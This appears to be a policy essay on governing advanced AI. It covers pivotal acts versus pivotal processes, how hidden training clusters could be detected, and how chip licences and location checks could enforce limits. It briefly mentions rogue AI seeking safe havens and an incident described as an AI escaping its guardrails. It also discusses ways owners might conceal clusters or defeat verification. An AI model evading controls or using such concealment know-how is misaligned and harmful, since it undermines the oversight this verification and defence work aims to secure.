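A pivotal process might not have to end in a dictatorship, because each state could control the emitters on its own soil and agree to use them under common rules. But a country that refused to install emitters would remain a safe place for a rogue AI. The other states would then have to either accept the gap or extend the network to that country against its will.

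### Should people rule out pivotal acts in advance?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had nothing against pivotal processes but objected to treating the idea of a pivotal act as shameful. He thought humanity would most likely need one, and that people who privately agreed with him would stop saying so if the idea became disreputable.

Bensinger also worried that a process would be too slow. He expected careful developers to be at a disadvantage already, because testing a system for safety takes time, and additional institutions and approvals would slow them down further. An elaborate plan can also go wrong in more ways, and its mistakes are harder to spot. He distinguished between "safer" in the sense of causing less harm directly and "safer" in the sense of leading to less harm overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and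 Drug Administration restricted testing for the virus. This reduced the harm that the tests themselves could cause, but Bensinger argued that the lack of tests did far more harm. A laboratory that refuses to carry out a pivotal act may likewise avoid causing a disaster but fail to prevent one.

Bensinger then supposed that Critch was right and that humanity probably does not need a pivotal act. Even then, he argued, there might be a 10% chance that it does, and it would be foolish to be unprepared for those cases. This argument depends on how much harm preparation does in the other 90% of cases, where it is unnecessary and could make companies fear one another and race. Suppose that preparation would raise the chance of survival by 30 percentage points if an act is needed, which is an average gain of 3 points across all cases. That gain would be cancelled if preparation lowered the chance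 of survival by about 3.3 points in the cases where no act is needed. If Critch's fears are justified, the loss could easily be larger.

Open discussion does much less harm than preparation inside a laboratory. People can debate whether an act might be necessary, and governments can study how to shut down hardware in an emergency, without any AI company planning to attack its competitors. Bensinger's argument is strongest as a defence of such discussion, and Critch's is strongest against the laboratory's secret plan. Their positions are more compatible than they appear in the comments, although Critch did want people to stop joking about such plans.

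They disagree more deeply about how likely each route is to work. Bensinger put the chance that humanity survives through a pivotal process, if it survives at all, at roughly 2 to 5%. A participant who defended Critch's approach gave the same 2 to 5% to acts planned as pivotal. He expected many smaller changes to add up, and complained that the idea of a pivotal act steers people away from them. Neither derived his figure from data, so the numbers are useful mainly as a measure of how far apart they were.

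Another commenter said the matter would be settled by a concrete description of a process that ends with the world in a safe state. In 2022, he knew of none as specific as burning all GPUs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues now supplies much of the missing detail, which partly answers the complaint about vagueness, but doubt remains about whether states would ever agree to such a treaty.

### Four tests

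Arbital's definition leaves out who acts, and Critch's distinction between acts and processes leaves out what happens to countries that refuse, so neither is enough on its own to classify a measure as defence or a pivotal act. But their disagreement raises four questions to ask of any proposal.

One question is whether the people affected consent. In international affairs people usually consent through their governments, so a company has consented in a limited sense to its own country's laws, even if it lobbied against them. A state that never joined an agreement has not consented to it. This question comes from Critch's account of force, which is based on violations of other people's property, so it covers sabotage even when nobody is injured.

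Critch's distinction between an act and a process suggests asking how many independent parties must agree. Three agencies that answer to the same president count as one party. The number may differ between building a system and using it, as it does for the emitter network.

It also matters whether the step can be undone, and by whom. Yudkowsky emphasises that people cannot learn from an error that kills everyone, and Critch prefers gradual change partly because it does not bet everything at once. An authority that wrongly switches off a cluster can switch it on again, whereas one that burns the chips can only buy new ones. Some steps can be reversed only by the group that took them together, which can be an advantage because a limit on AI that any one member could undo at will would not last long.

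The final test, from Arbital, is whether the step settles the outcome or at least drastically improves it. A delay passes only if somebody can use the time. For example, a six-year delay would be decisive if alignment researchers needed five more years, but nearly worthless if they needed fifty.

Whether a measure is pivotal in Arbital's sense depends only on its outcome. Consent and the number of independent parties help show whether it is legitimate, and whether it can be undone shows how serious a mistake would be.

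### Applying the tests

Suppose one country passes a law requiring a licence for every training run above a certain size. In a democracy, at least, the developers it binds have consented through their own political system. Lawmakers have to pass the law and courts can strike it down, so several bodies have a say, although all belong to one state. A later parliament can repeal it. Repeal would not bring back a company that went bankrupt while waiting for a licence, but ordinary regulation carries the same risk.

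Even if the United States passed the law, it would probably not settle the outcome. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a strict American law could stop a large share of the biggest runs. But Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. If they could connect all of this compute and ran it at half speed, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three weeks. An American law would gain time and might persuade other countries to follow, so it could be part of a pivotal process.

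US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a related measure, the AI Kill Switch Act. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), describes it as a 15-page bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model, or cut off its customers, on request or in a crisis. Lieu justified it partly by citing an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of an AI escaping its guardrails. The bill deals with models already in use, while a licensing law deals with training, but the tests give similar results. Consent is more complicated, because the kill switch could also cut off foreign customers of American AI companies, who did not elect the lawmakers who would create it. According to reports that Mowshowitz mentions, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats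 only a day earlier to play down talk of an American "kill switch" for technology.

How close the emitter network comes to a pivotal act depends on who can fire it. If every state controls the emitters on its own territory, the states have consented to the network and each decides whether to fire its own part. If one centre can fire anywhere, a single operator decides for every country, including those that refused to join. States can later dismantle emitters they control, but a central operator could refuse to give up the network. Nobody could repair the burned chips in either case. Central control is more likely to settle the outcome because it leaves rogue AI nowhere to hide, but it would also be much more dangerous to everyone if the operator became corrupt or a rogue AI took over the controls.

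Burning all GPUs fails most of the tests by a wide margin. The owners have not consented, and one laboratory decides for the whole world. If the laboratory burned the GPUs only once, manufacturers could replace them. At the price given earlier for the hidden cluster, replacing the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $600 billion. That is an enormous sum, but AI development could continue, so a single burning would not clearly be pivotal. If the laboratory kept destroying every new cluster, the act would be pivotal because nobody else could undo it. It would drastically change every developer's situation, although researchers would still have to solve alignment while the destruction continued.

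The table sets these cases beside two more, a treaty that limits training worldwide and an attack on the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips.

| Measure | Do those affected consent? | Who must agree? | Can it be undone? | Does it settle the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing law | Mostly, through their own state | Lawmakers and courts of one state | Yes, by repeal | No |
| Emitters that each state fires only at home | Yes | Each state, for its own territory | The network can, the burned chips cannot | Only if every important state joins |
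| Emitters that one centre fires anywhere | Not in states that refuse | One operator | Only if the operator allows it | Possibly |
| Burning all GPUs and every replacement | No | One laboratory | Only by the laboratory | Yes, if humanity uses the time |
| Worldwide treaty on training | Yes, through their states | Every state that signs | Yes, if the signatories agree | Yes, if it holds and humanity uses the time |
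| Sabotage of one hidden cluster | No | One state | Yes, at the cost of new chips | No |

### Where the tests come apart

The table shows that an action's force and its size are separate matters, although people often talk as if a pivotal act were just very aggressive enforcement.

A treaty can be consensual and still pivotal. If every state with a significant number of chips agreed to stop dangerous training, and the agreement held until researchers had solved alignment, humanity's chances would improve drastically. By Arbital's measure, the effect could be as large as burning all the GPUs. Critch would call the treaty a pivotal process, since no single party could bring it about. A treaty stops being fully consensual when its members enforce it against a state that never signed.

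Hardening could also be pivotal. If software, buildings and public health became so secure that no rogue AI could do lasting harm, the dangerous period would end without anyone touching another person's computer. Most supporters of hardening hope for something close to this, and the doubt is whether it can work. Hardening becomes coercive at a different point, when the defender acts on other people's property without permission. A company that repairs its own servers, or offers the repair to its customers, is hardening. If it broke into a stranger's server to install the same repair, that would be slightly coercive. If it destroyed the server because an AI there might one day attack, it would be doing on a small scale what the emitters do.

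The attack on the single cluster shows the reverse. A state that sends saboteurs to wreck 10,000 chips in another country has used force without consent and may start a war. But the attack is not pivotal, because it barely reduces the world's supply of compute and other developers would carry on as before. Destroying the whole stock would take some 2,000 attacks of the same size, and long before the last one, the remaining owners would have hidden their clusters, put them under military protection or struck back.

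## Can an undeclared training cluster be found?

Nobody can inspect, sanction or sabotage a cluster without knowing it exists. The chance of finding one depends mainly on its size and on how much the host state helps with the search. If foreign governments can detect clusters from outside a country, they can monitor states that never agreed to be monitored; otherwise, they have to search inside the country, with or without the host's permission.

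Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and grouped the measures by purpose. Some are meant to stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, some to make sure new chips go into monitored buildings, and some to find chips that are already hidden. They then estimated how well the search methods would work on clusters of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as clusters get smaller. A small hidden cluster produces few signs that anyone could notice, whereas inspectors can watch chips in a known building whatever the cluster's size.

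### Photographs of cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Most of the cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts recognise AI data centres by looking for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A factory or warehouse may have one of these features but is unlikely to have them all.

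The analysts can also estimate how much power the computers draw. They use the size and number of the fans to work out how much heat each cooling unit can remove, multiply by the number of units, and allow for heat from lights and power supplies. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

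A government can photograph another state's territory from orbit without that state's permission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing an area the size of China once would cost about $144 million, which a large government could afford.

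Finding a data centre in all those images is harder. FAS considers satellite images useful for following construction but poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. For example, a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. In that case, the analyst already knew where to look. Epoch AI's analysts also often start with news and company announcements. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognised buildings that resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A state hiding a cluster would try to keep it out of the news.

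An aeroplane or drone can take sharper pictures than a satellite, including from the side. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre, but photographs from a flight over the site showed 35. The photographers needed access to American airspace. A state can refuse such access, so aerial photography works worst against the states most likely to conceal a large cluster.

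Thermal cameras can show whether a building is in use. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres and said it revealed activity inside a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. But the site belongs to a bitcoin-mining firm, and bitcoin mining also turns large amounts of electricity into heat, so even if the claim is right, the image doesn't show that AI was being trained there.

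### The 10-megawatt limit

The estimate that satellites reliably reveal clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from Joshua Clymer's program for classifying buildings in satellite images. In his sample, the program recognised every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the limit might lie there because smaller clusters can use ordinary cooling equipment. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres is suspicious. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chiller found in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of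 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with outdoor units like those of an ordinary air conditioner.

They also warn that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. It shows that clusters of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones can't be. More effort might reveal smaller clusters, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Four missed buildings are also too few to determine the detection limit precisely, and none of them drew between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues reach a similar judgement without a separate test. They think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of around 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

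Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false-alarm rate, which also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 buildings large enough to hold such a cluster and the program wrongly flags 1% of them. Someone would have to check those 1,000 buildings, about as many as there are data centres in the world drawing more than 10 megawatts.

The limit is also measured in electricity, and newer chips do more computation with the same amount. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* puts 43,000 H100-equivalents on 36 megawatts in North Carolina, or about 1,200 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives about 840 per megawatt at that site today and projects about 2,300 for late 2028. At that density, a 10-megawatt building would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, so the largest cluster that could escape a satellite search would have more than twice as much compute as today.

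### Electricity, sales and people

A data centre uses roughly the same amount of electricity at night as during the day, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An investigator with a utility's records can therefore look for large, steady loads. Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have them too, and American officials have identified 137 such mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Somebody therefore has to visit each suspicious site. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre.

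Utilities are unlikely to share their records with foreign investigators without the host state's approval. A cluster's owner can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a state with such a reactor could run a cluster of that size without connecting it to the grid.

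With sales records, an investigator can start with the seller. Manufacturers and distributors know which companies bought their chips. If a company bought 20,000 and declared a cluster of 8,000, it has to explain where the other 12,000 are. The United States could ask Nvidia for these records without asking the buyer's government. It could not do this with Huawei's sales inside China, and sales records don't show where smuggled chips end up. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

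Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so the suppliers' documents could reveal a site that the chip records missed. They would also check declared data centres for hidden rooms, which matters because a cluster doesn't need its own building. A hidden cluster drawing 10 megawatts inside a site the size of Google's in Omaha would add only about 4% to the site's power use. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so they are too imprecise to reveal the difference.

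The engineers who design the cooling, the technicians who replace broken parts and the researchers who write the training code might also report an undeclared cluster. A foreign government can recruit a spy among them without the host government's consent, but interviews by international inspectors and legal protection for whistleblowers require the host's help. How closely such programmes should watch researchers is also a question about limits on power. A small cluster has fewer workers who could report it.

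Some methods are useful mainly for confirming a suspicion. Agencies can intercept a building's internet traffic, but the heavy traffic of a training run passes between the chips inside, and the owner can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Ground sensors can detect vibration from fans and compressors, even at an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby, and the owner can dampen the vibration.

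The table lists what each method requires from the host and how useful Scher and colleagues think it would be for checking another state's compliance. Their ratings are opinions, and no one has tried these methods together against a state that was hiding chips.

| Method | Help needed from the host state | Smallest cluster for which they rate it very useful (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | 10,000 |
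| Aerial images | Access to airspace | 10,000 |
| Electricity records | Access to utilities' data | 10,000 |
| Chip sales records | Little, if the sellers are abroad | 16 |
| Inspections | Entry to buildings | 100 |
| Whistleblowers | None to listen, but laws to protect them | 16 |
| Spies and interviews | None for spies, access for interviews | None, only somewhat useful at any size |

Satellite images are the only physical search method in the table that works without the host's help, and they stop being very useful at a cluster size of 10,000. Below that size, foreign governments without access to the country would have to rely on sellers abroad and on people willing to talk.

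### How many chips could be hidden?

An investigator can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, counted as H100-equivalents, to the companies that owned them, but the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites and used public sources, so a government that made a serious effort could find more.

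Epoch AI has since found more sites itself, and it now estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and that a standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Its experience therefore supports the satellite method more for well-publicised sites than for hidden ones.

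Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000.

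### Hiding a cluster on purpose

The 10-megawatt limit applies to owners who don't try to hide their clusters. If they do try, Koopmanschap and Barten say, nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. An owner might generate their own electricity, put the cooling equipment indoors or choose a building that already has a reason to use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that there is little research on concealment and that their conclusions about it are very uncertain.

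*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney for two years, and the Chinese company Highlander operates data centre capsules off Hainan. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing kinds of submarine cable can supply, and seawater would cool it.

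The main difficulty with running a cluster on the seabed is maintenance. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often have to unplug and reconnect cables or clean dust off them, which they cannot easily do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare connections, but Teague and colleagues expect high costs and long delays.

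If a state managed it anyway, the cluster would be hard to see once it was running. Teague and colleagues estimated how much it would warm the sea as follows:

warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

A 200-megawatt cluster 100 metres wide would warm seawater by about 0.3°C in a current of 0.17 metres per second, assuming the heat mixes through a depth of 10 metres and seawater has a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree. Most coastal currents are faster, so the warming would usually be smaller, and the temperature of the sea surface naturally varies by 0.3°C. A lake or sheltered bay would be a poor hiding place, because still water could warm by 0.7°C or, in summer, by about 2.4°C.

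Detecting the cluster by sound would also be difficult. A floating microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the 100 or 120 hertz hum of the cluster's transformers. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so the microphone would probably have to be inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum, so the sound alone would not identify a data centre.

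Construction of an undersea cluster would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these can lay the large power cables it would need. The ships carry radio trackers, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its tracker off. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely put a cluster underground or disguise it as an ordinary industrial building. Their figures are rough calculations, but the conclusion does not depend on precise values, because clusters on land are simpler to build and repair.

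Maintenance is less of a problem for smaller clusters. If interruptions are proportional to the number of chips, a cluster of 10,000 would have about five a day, and one of 1,000 would have one every two days. The study's reassuring result for 100,000 chips therefore may not apply to the smaller clusters that are already hard to find by satellite.

### How long must the cluster stay hidden?

A search also has to succeed in time. Suppose that each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, slightly less than the half speed assumed earlier. The time a run takes is

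time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

Ten thousand chips that together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Planning and building a data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months, so searchers have their best chance of finding it long before the training run begins. If the owner installs the chips in an existing building, searchers may have much less time.

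A looser limit on training would give searchers more time to find a hidden cluster. A cluster of 10,000 chips that went undetected for a year would have time to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but not one of 10²⁷.

It would take 16 chips about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set their limit for unmonitored chips at 16 partly because a group trying to break the ban with so few would have to wait so long. They calculate shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips work at half speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An authority would be safer planning with the shorter times. Two years is still a long time to run a secret project, but one this small would give searchers little to find.

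### When a run needs fewer chips

These times apply to a fixed number of FLOP, but better methods keep reducing the number needed. If that number keeps falling threefold a year, as mentioned earlier, a run that now needs 10,000 chips, a cluster that satellites can probably find, would within four years need only a container or two of chips.

The threefold rate is an estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows how many chips the same run would need at other rates.

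| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Now | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10,000 | 2,500 | 625 |
| Threefold | 10,000 | 1,100 | 120 |
| Fivefold | 10,000 | 400 | 16 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the cluster would be well below the satellite limit within two years. Other methods would therefore still become necessary if the estimated rate is wrong, though the timing would change.

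An authority that wanted to keep preventing the same ability would also have to lower its limit or stop better methods from spreading. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and 16 chips could train it in about three weeks instead of five years. A 16-chip limit would then have lost most of its purpose. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how far such restrictions could slow the fall in compute needed.

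Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if factories sent every new chip to a monitored building, the authority would have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because nobody could add to them afterwards. Any chips it missed would wear out, but better training methods could more than make up for the loss. If half of a hidden stock broke down in four years while methods became three times as efficient each year, the remaining half could still train about 40 times as many models of a given ability as the whole stock could at the start.

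### Training spread over many sites

A developer may not need to keep all its chips in one place. In ordinary training, the chips combine their proposed changes to the weights after every batch of data. This may happen every few seconds, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. In low-bandwidth training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches, and the sites exchange their changes only occasionally.

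A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending that much over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many homes can buy, takes about 27 minutes. That is too slow to do after every batch, but a site could do it once or twice a day without losing much time. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so training an equally good model may take more computation.

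Baker and colleagues warn that the growing success of decentralised training makes inspections for hidden clusters harder. A cluster spread over 100 sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million at 2025 prices. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days if spreading the work did not reduce efficiency, or 36 days if it halved efficiency. Each site would draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes, and would be too small to require declaration under the treaty.

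The 100 sites would still break the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, because those rules count chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task. Chips also count as one cluster if the machines exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection, and the rules limit how much memory an undeclared set of chips may have. The treaty would restrict research on decentralised training as well. But the same-task rule would be hard to apply, since an inspector who visited one site would find a legal number of chips. To prove a breach, the authority would have to discover the connection between the sites, perhaps from a common buyer, an informant or the traffic among them. A common buyer would be much harder to identify if the owner bought chips under a hundred different names.

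### From data centres to ordinary buildings

The smaller a cluster is, the more places it could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, compared with at most 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Many other buildings use as much electricity as these smaller data centres, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of about that size. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register all clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day of their treaty, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. They allow two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips and don't expect anyone ever to register single chips.

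Finding small clusters also requires more intrusive monitoring. A foreign government can find a large cluster in satellite photographs, without entering the country or asking for records. Finding a small one means studying electricity bills, tracing individual purchases and searching warehouses, offices and perhaps homes. In a state that joined an agreement, domestic authorities could do this under their own laws, and other members could check their work. The state would have consented, although the owner of a searched building might not have. In a state that never joined, foreign governments would have to rely on spying or force.

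Failure to find a small cluster would also become weaker and weaker evidence that none exists. A state with no hidden chips would struggle to prove this to a suspicious rival, because the rival would know its own search could have missed them. The honest state could open more of its buildings to inspectors, or the rival could act on suspicion alone. If chips identified themselves and could run only with permission, the rival would have less need to search, although older chips without such controls would remain.

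## What can be enforced through the chips themselves, and who holds the keys?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms work through the chip itself or its firmware, the basic software that starts a chip and controls how it runs. Some only report where the chip is or what it is doing, while others can limit the chip or stop it. An authority that can stop the chips can end a forbidden training run without the owner's cooperation and without knowing where the chips are, whereas one that only receives reports still has to persuade or force the owner to end it.

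### Signatures and keys

Most of these mechanisms rely on digital signatures. The signer creates two linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key that anyone may see. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that message. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, so whoever holds it decides which messages a chip will accept.

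AI chips already use signatures in two ways. An advanced chip has its own private key, which lets it prove its identity to another computer, a process called attestation. The chip also checks its firmware. An Nvidia H100 starts only if Nvidia has signed the firmware and the version isn't too old. This protects customers from altered software, but also means a government can't add a rule to an Nvidia chip unless Nvidia signs it. Owners have some control too, because they can decline to install an update.

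*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was an early plan to use such features for verification. Firmware would record traces of training, developers would keep records that explained the traces, and governments would track every new chip from the factory to prevent secret stockpiles. Shavit excluded personal computers because he thought policing them would be unethical. He also acknowledged that governments might be unable to upgrade, or even find, the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already in use.

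### Registries and random returns

A registry records each chip's serial number and owner. No government has a complete one, although the United States already requires some foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, create a central registry and check it by asking owners at random to present particular chips. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to an American embassy or consulate, which leaves little time to fetch it from another country.

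A few requests can reveal a large diversion. The chance of asking for at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of requests)

If an owner of 10,000 chips has secretly sold 1,000, 22 requests give a 90% chance of catching him and 44 give 99%. If he has sold only 100, it takes about 230 requests to reach 90%. The work would be familiar to data centres. At one American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 AI chips each year because of faults.

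A smuggler could put the right serial number on the wrong chip. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors replica servers that didn't work but carried the right labels. Inspectors would have caught the replicas if they had switched on the chips and checked that each one could sign a message with its private key.

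### Location checks by signal delay

A server at a known place can test a chip's location over the internet. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or have a poor connection.

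Researchers have built a basic version of location verification for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to show which country a chip is in, unless the chip is near a border, but too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

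An owner could try to cheat by extracting a chip's private key and answering from another machine in the permitted place, or by taking over one of the servers. If the authority allows extra time for slow connections, an owner with a fast private line could use that allowance to put the chip farther away. The check also doesn't work while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship. It can't show who is using a chip either, so chips in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting them.

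Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, also describe a location lock, which goes beyond reporting and restricts a chip that cannot confirm it is in a permitted area. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends a similar feature against smuggling. With a lock, whoever runs the servers could disable a particular chip by not answering its requests. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips send their requests anonymously, or accept answers from servers belonging to several states.

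### Licences that run out

An offline licence lets a chip work only for a limited time. James Petrie designed a version simple enough to add to existing chips through a firmware update, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). A regulator issues small signed files. Each file names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain amount of work, measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip. The licence in Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. The chip uses it as follows:

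1. When it starts, the chip checks that its maker signed the firmware, then looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the regulator's signature is valid, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If so, it records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and begins work.
4. It subtracts each cycle from the allowance. At zero it stops until it has another valid licence.

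The method is "offline" because the chip never has to connect to the internet. The owner could request licences by email and load them manually.

This is still only a design. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a first version in about three months and have it on chips within a year, and that a more secure version built into the hardware would take two to four years. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. An attacker might find a flaw in the firmware, interfere with the counter or restore the chip's memory to an earlier state so that it accepts an old licence. Petrie expects physical attacks to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could write licences for every chip, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign, for example two-thirds of an approved group.

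### How a licence becomes a kill switch

Petrie and colleagues consider a licence that needs renewal the only reliable form of remote shutdown, because an owner who controls every cable that reaches the chip can block a command to stop but can't forge the renewal the chip needs to keep running.

If chips need a licence to run at all and one government signs the licences, that government can shut down any of these chips by not renewing its licence. It needs no soldiers and perhaps no court order, and the owner may struggle to tell a deliberate refusal from a delay in the paperwork. This would be true even if the government had introduced licences only to make stolen chips useless.

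The shutdown would take effect only when the chips' licences ran out. Petrie proposes recording used licences in a small permanent memory, which may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one of 100 bits, licences would have to last about 18 days each to cover a chip's five-year working life. In 18 days, a cluster of 10,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier could reach 10²⁴ FLOP six times. The owner could also save up licences, so Petrie suggests that, before issuing more, regulators ask for proof that the owner has used the old ones.

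A licence can be much narrower than this. Chips might need one only for very large training runs, or they might always allow a basic set of activities, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. One such right could be to run any program on a cluster too small to be dangerous. But an authority couldn't reliably revoke such a right, so a loophole in it would be permanent.

### Proof of what was trained

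Under Shavit's plan, an inspector could check a training run without taking the model away. The firmware would periodically save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would choose chips at random and ask for the transcript that matched each saved copy. The inspector and developer would then repeat parts of the training to see whether it produced the same weights. To protect trade secrets, the inspector would compare hashes, short codes computed from the data, rather than the data itself.

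This shows what the chips did, but the developer also has to show that they did nothing else. Petrie and colleagues propose adding up all the work a data centre can account for and comparing the total with its capacity. A lower limit requires more accurate sums. In 30 days, 10,000 chips at 40% of full speed perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the owner can't account for a tenth of that, the missing 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to reach the threshold of the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. Under a ban at 10²⁷, the same gap would not matter.

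Researchers have already used security features on current chips to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also consider separate devices that record the traffic between chips or measure their power use, some of which could work with older chips. They expect determined states to be able to get around both the chip features and the devices until engineers have done much more research.

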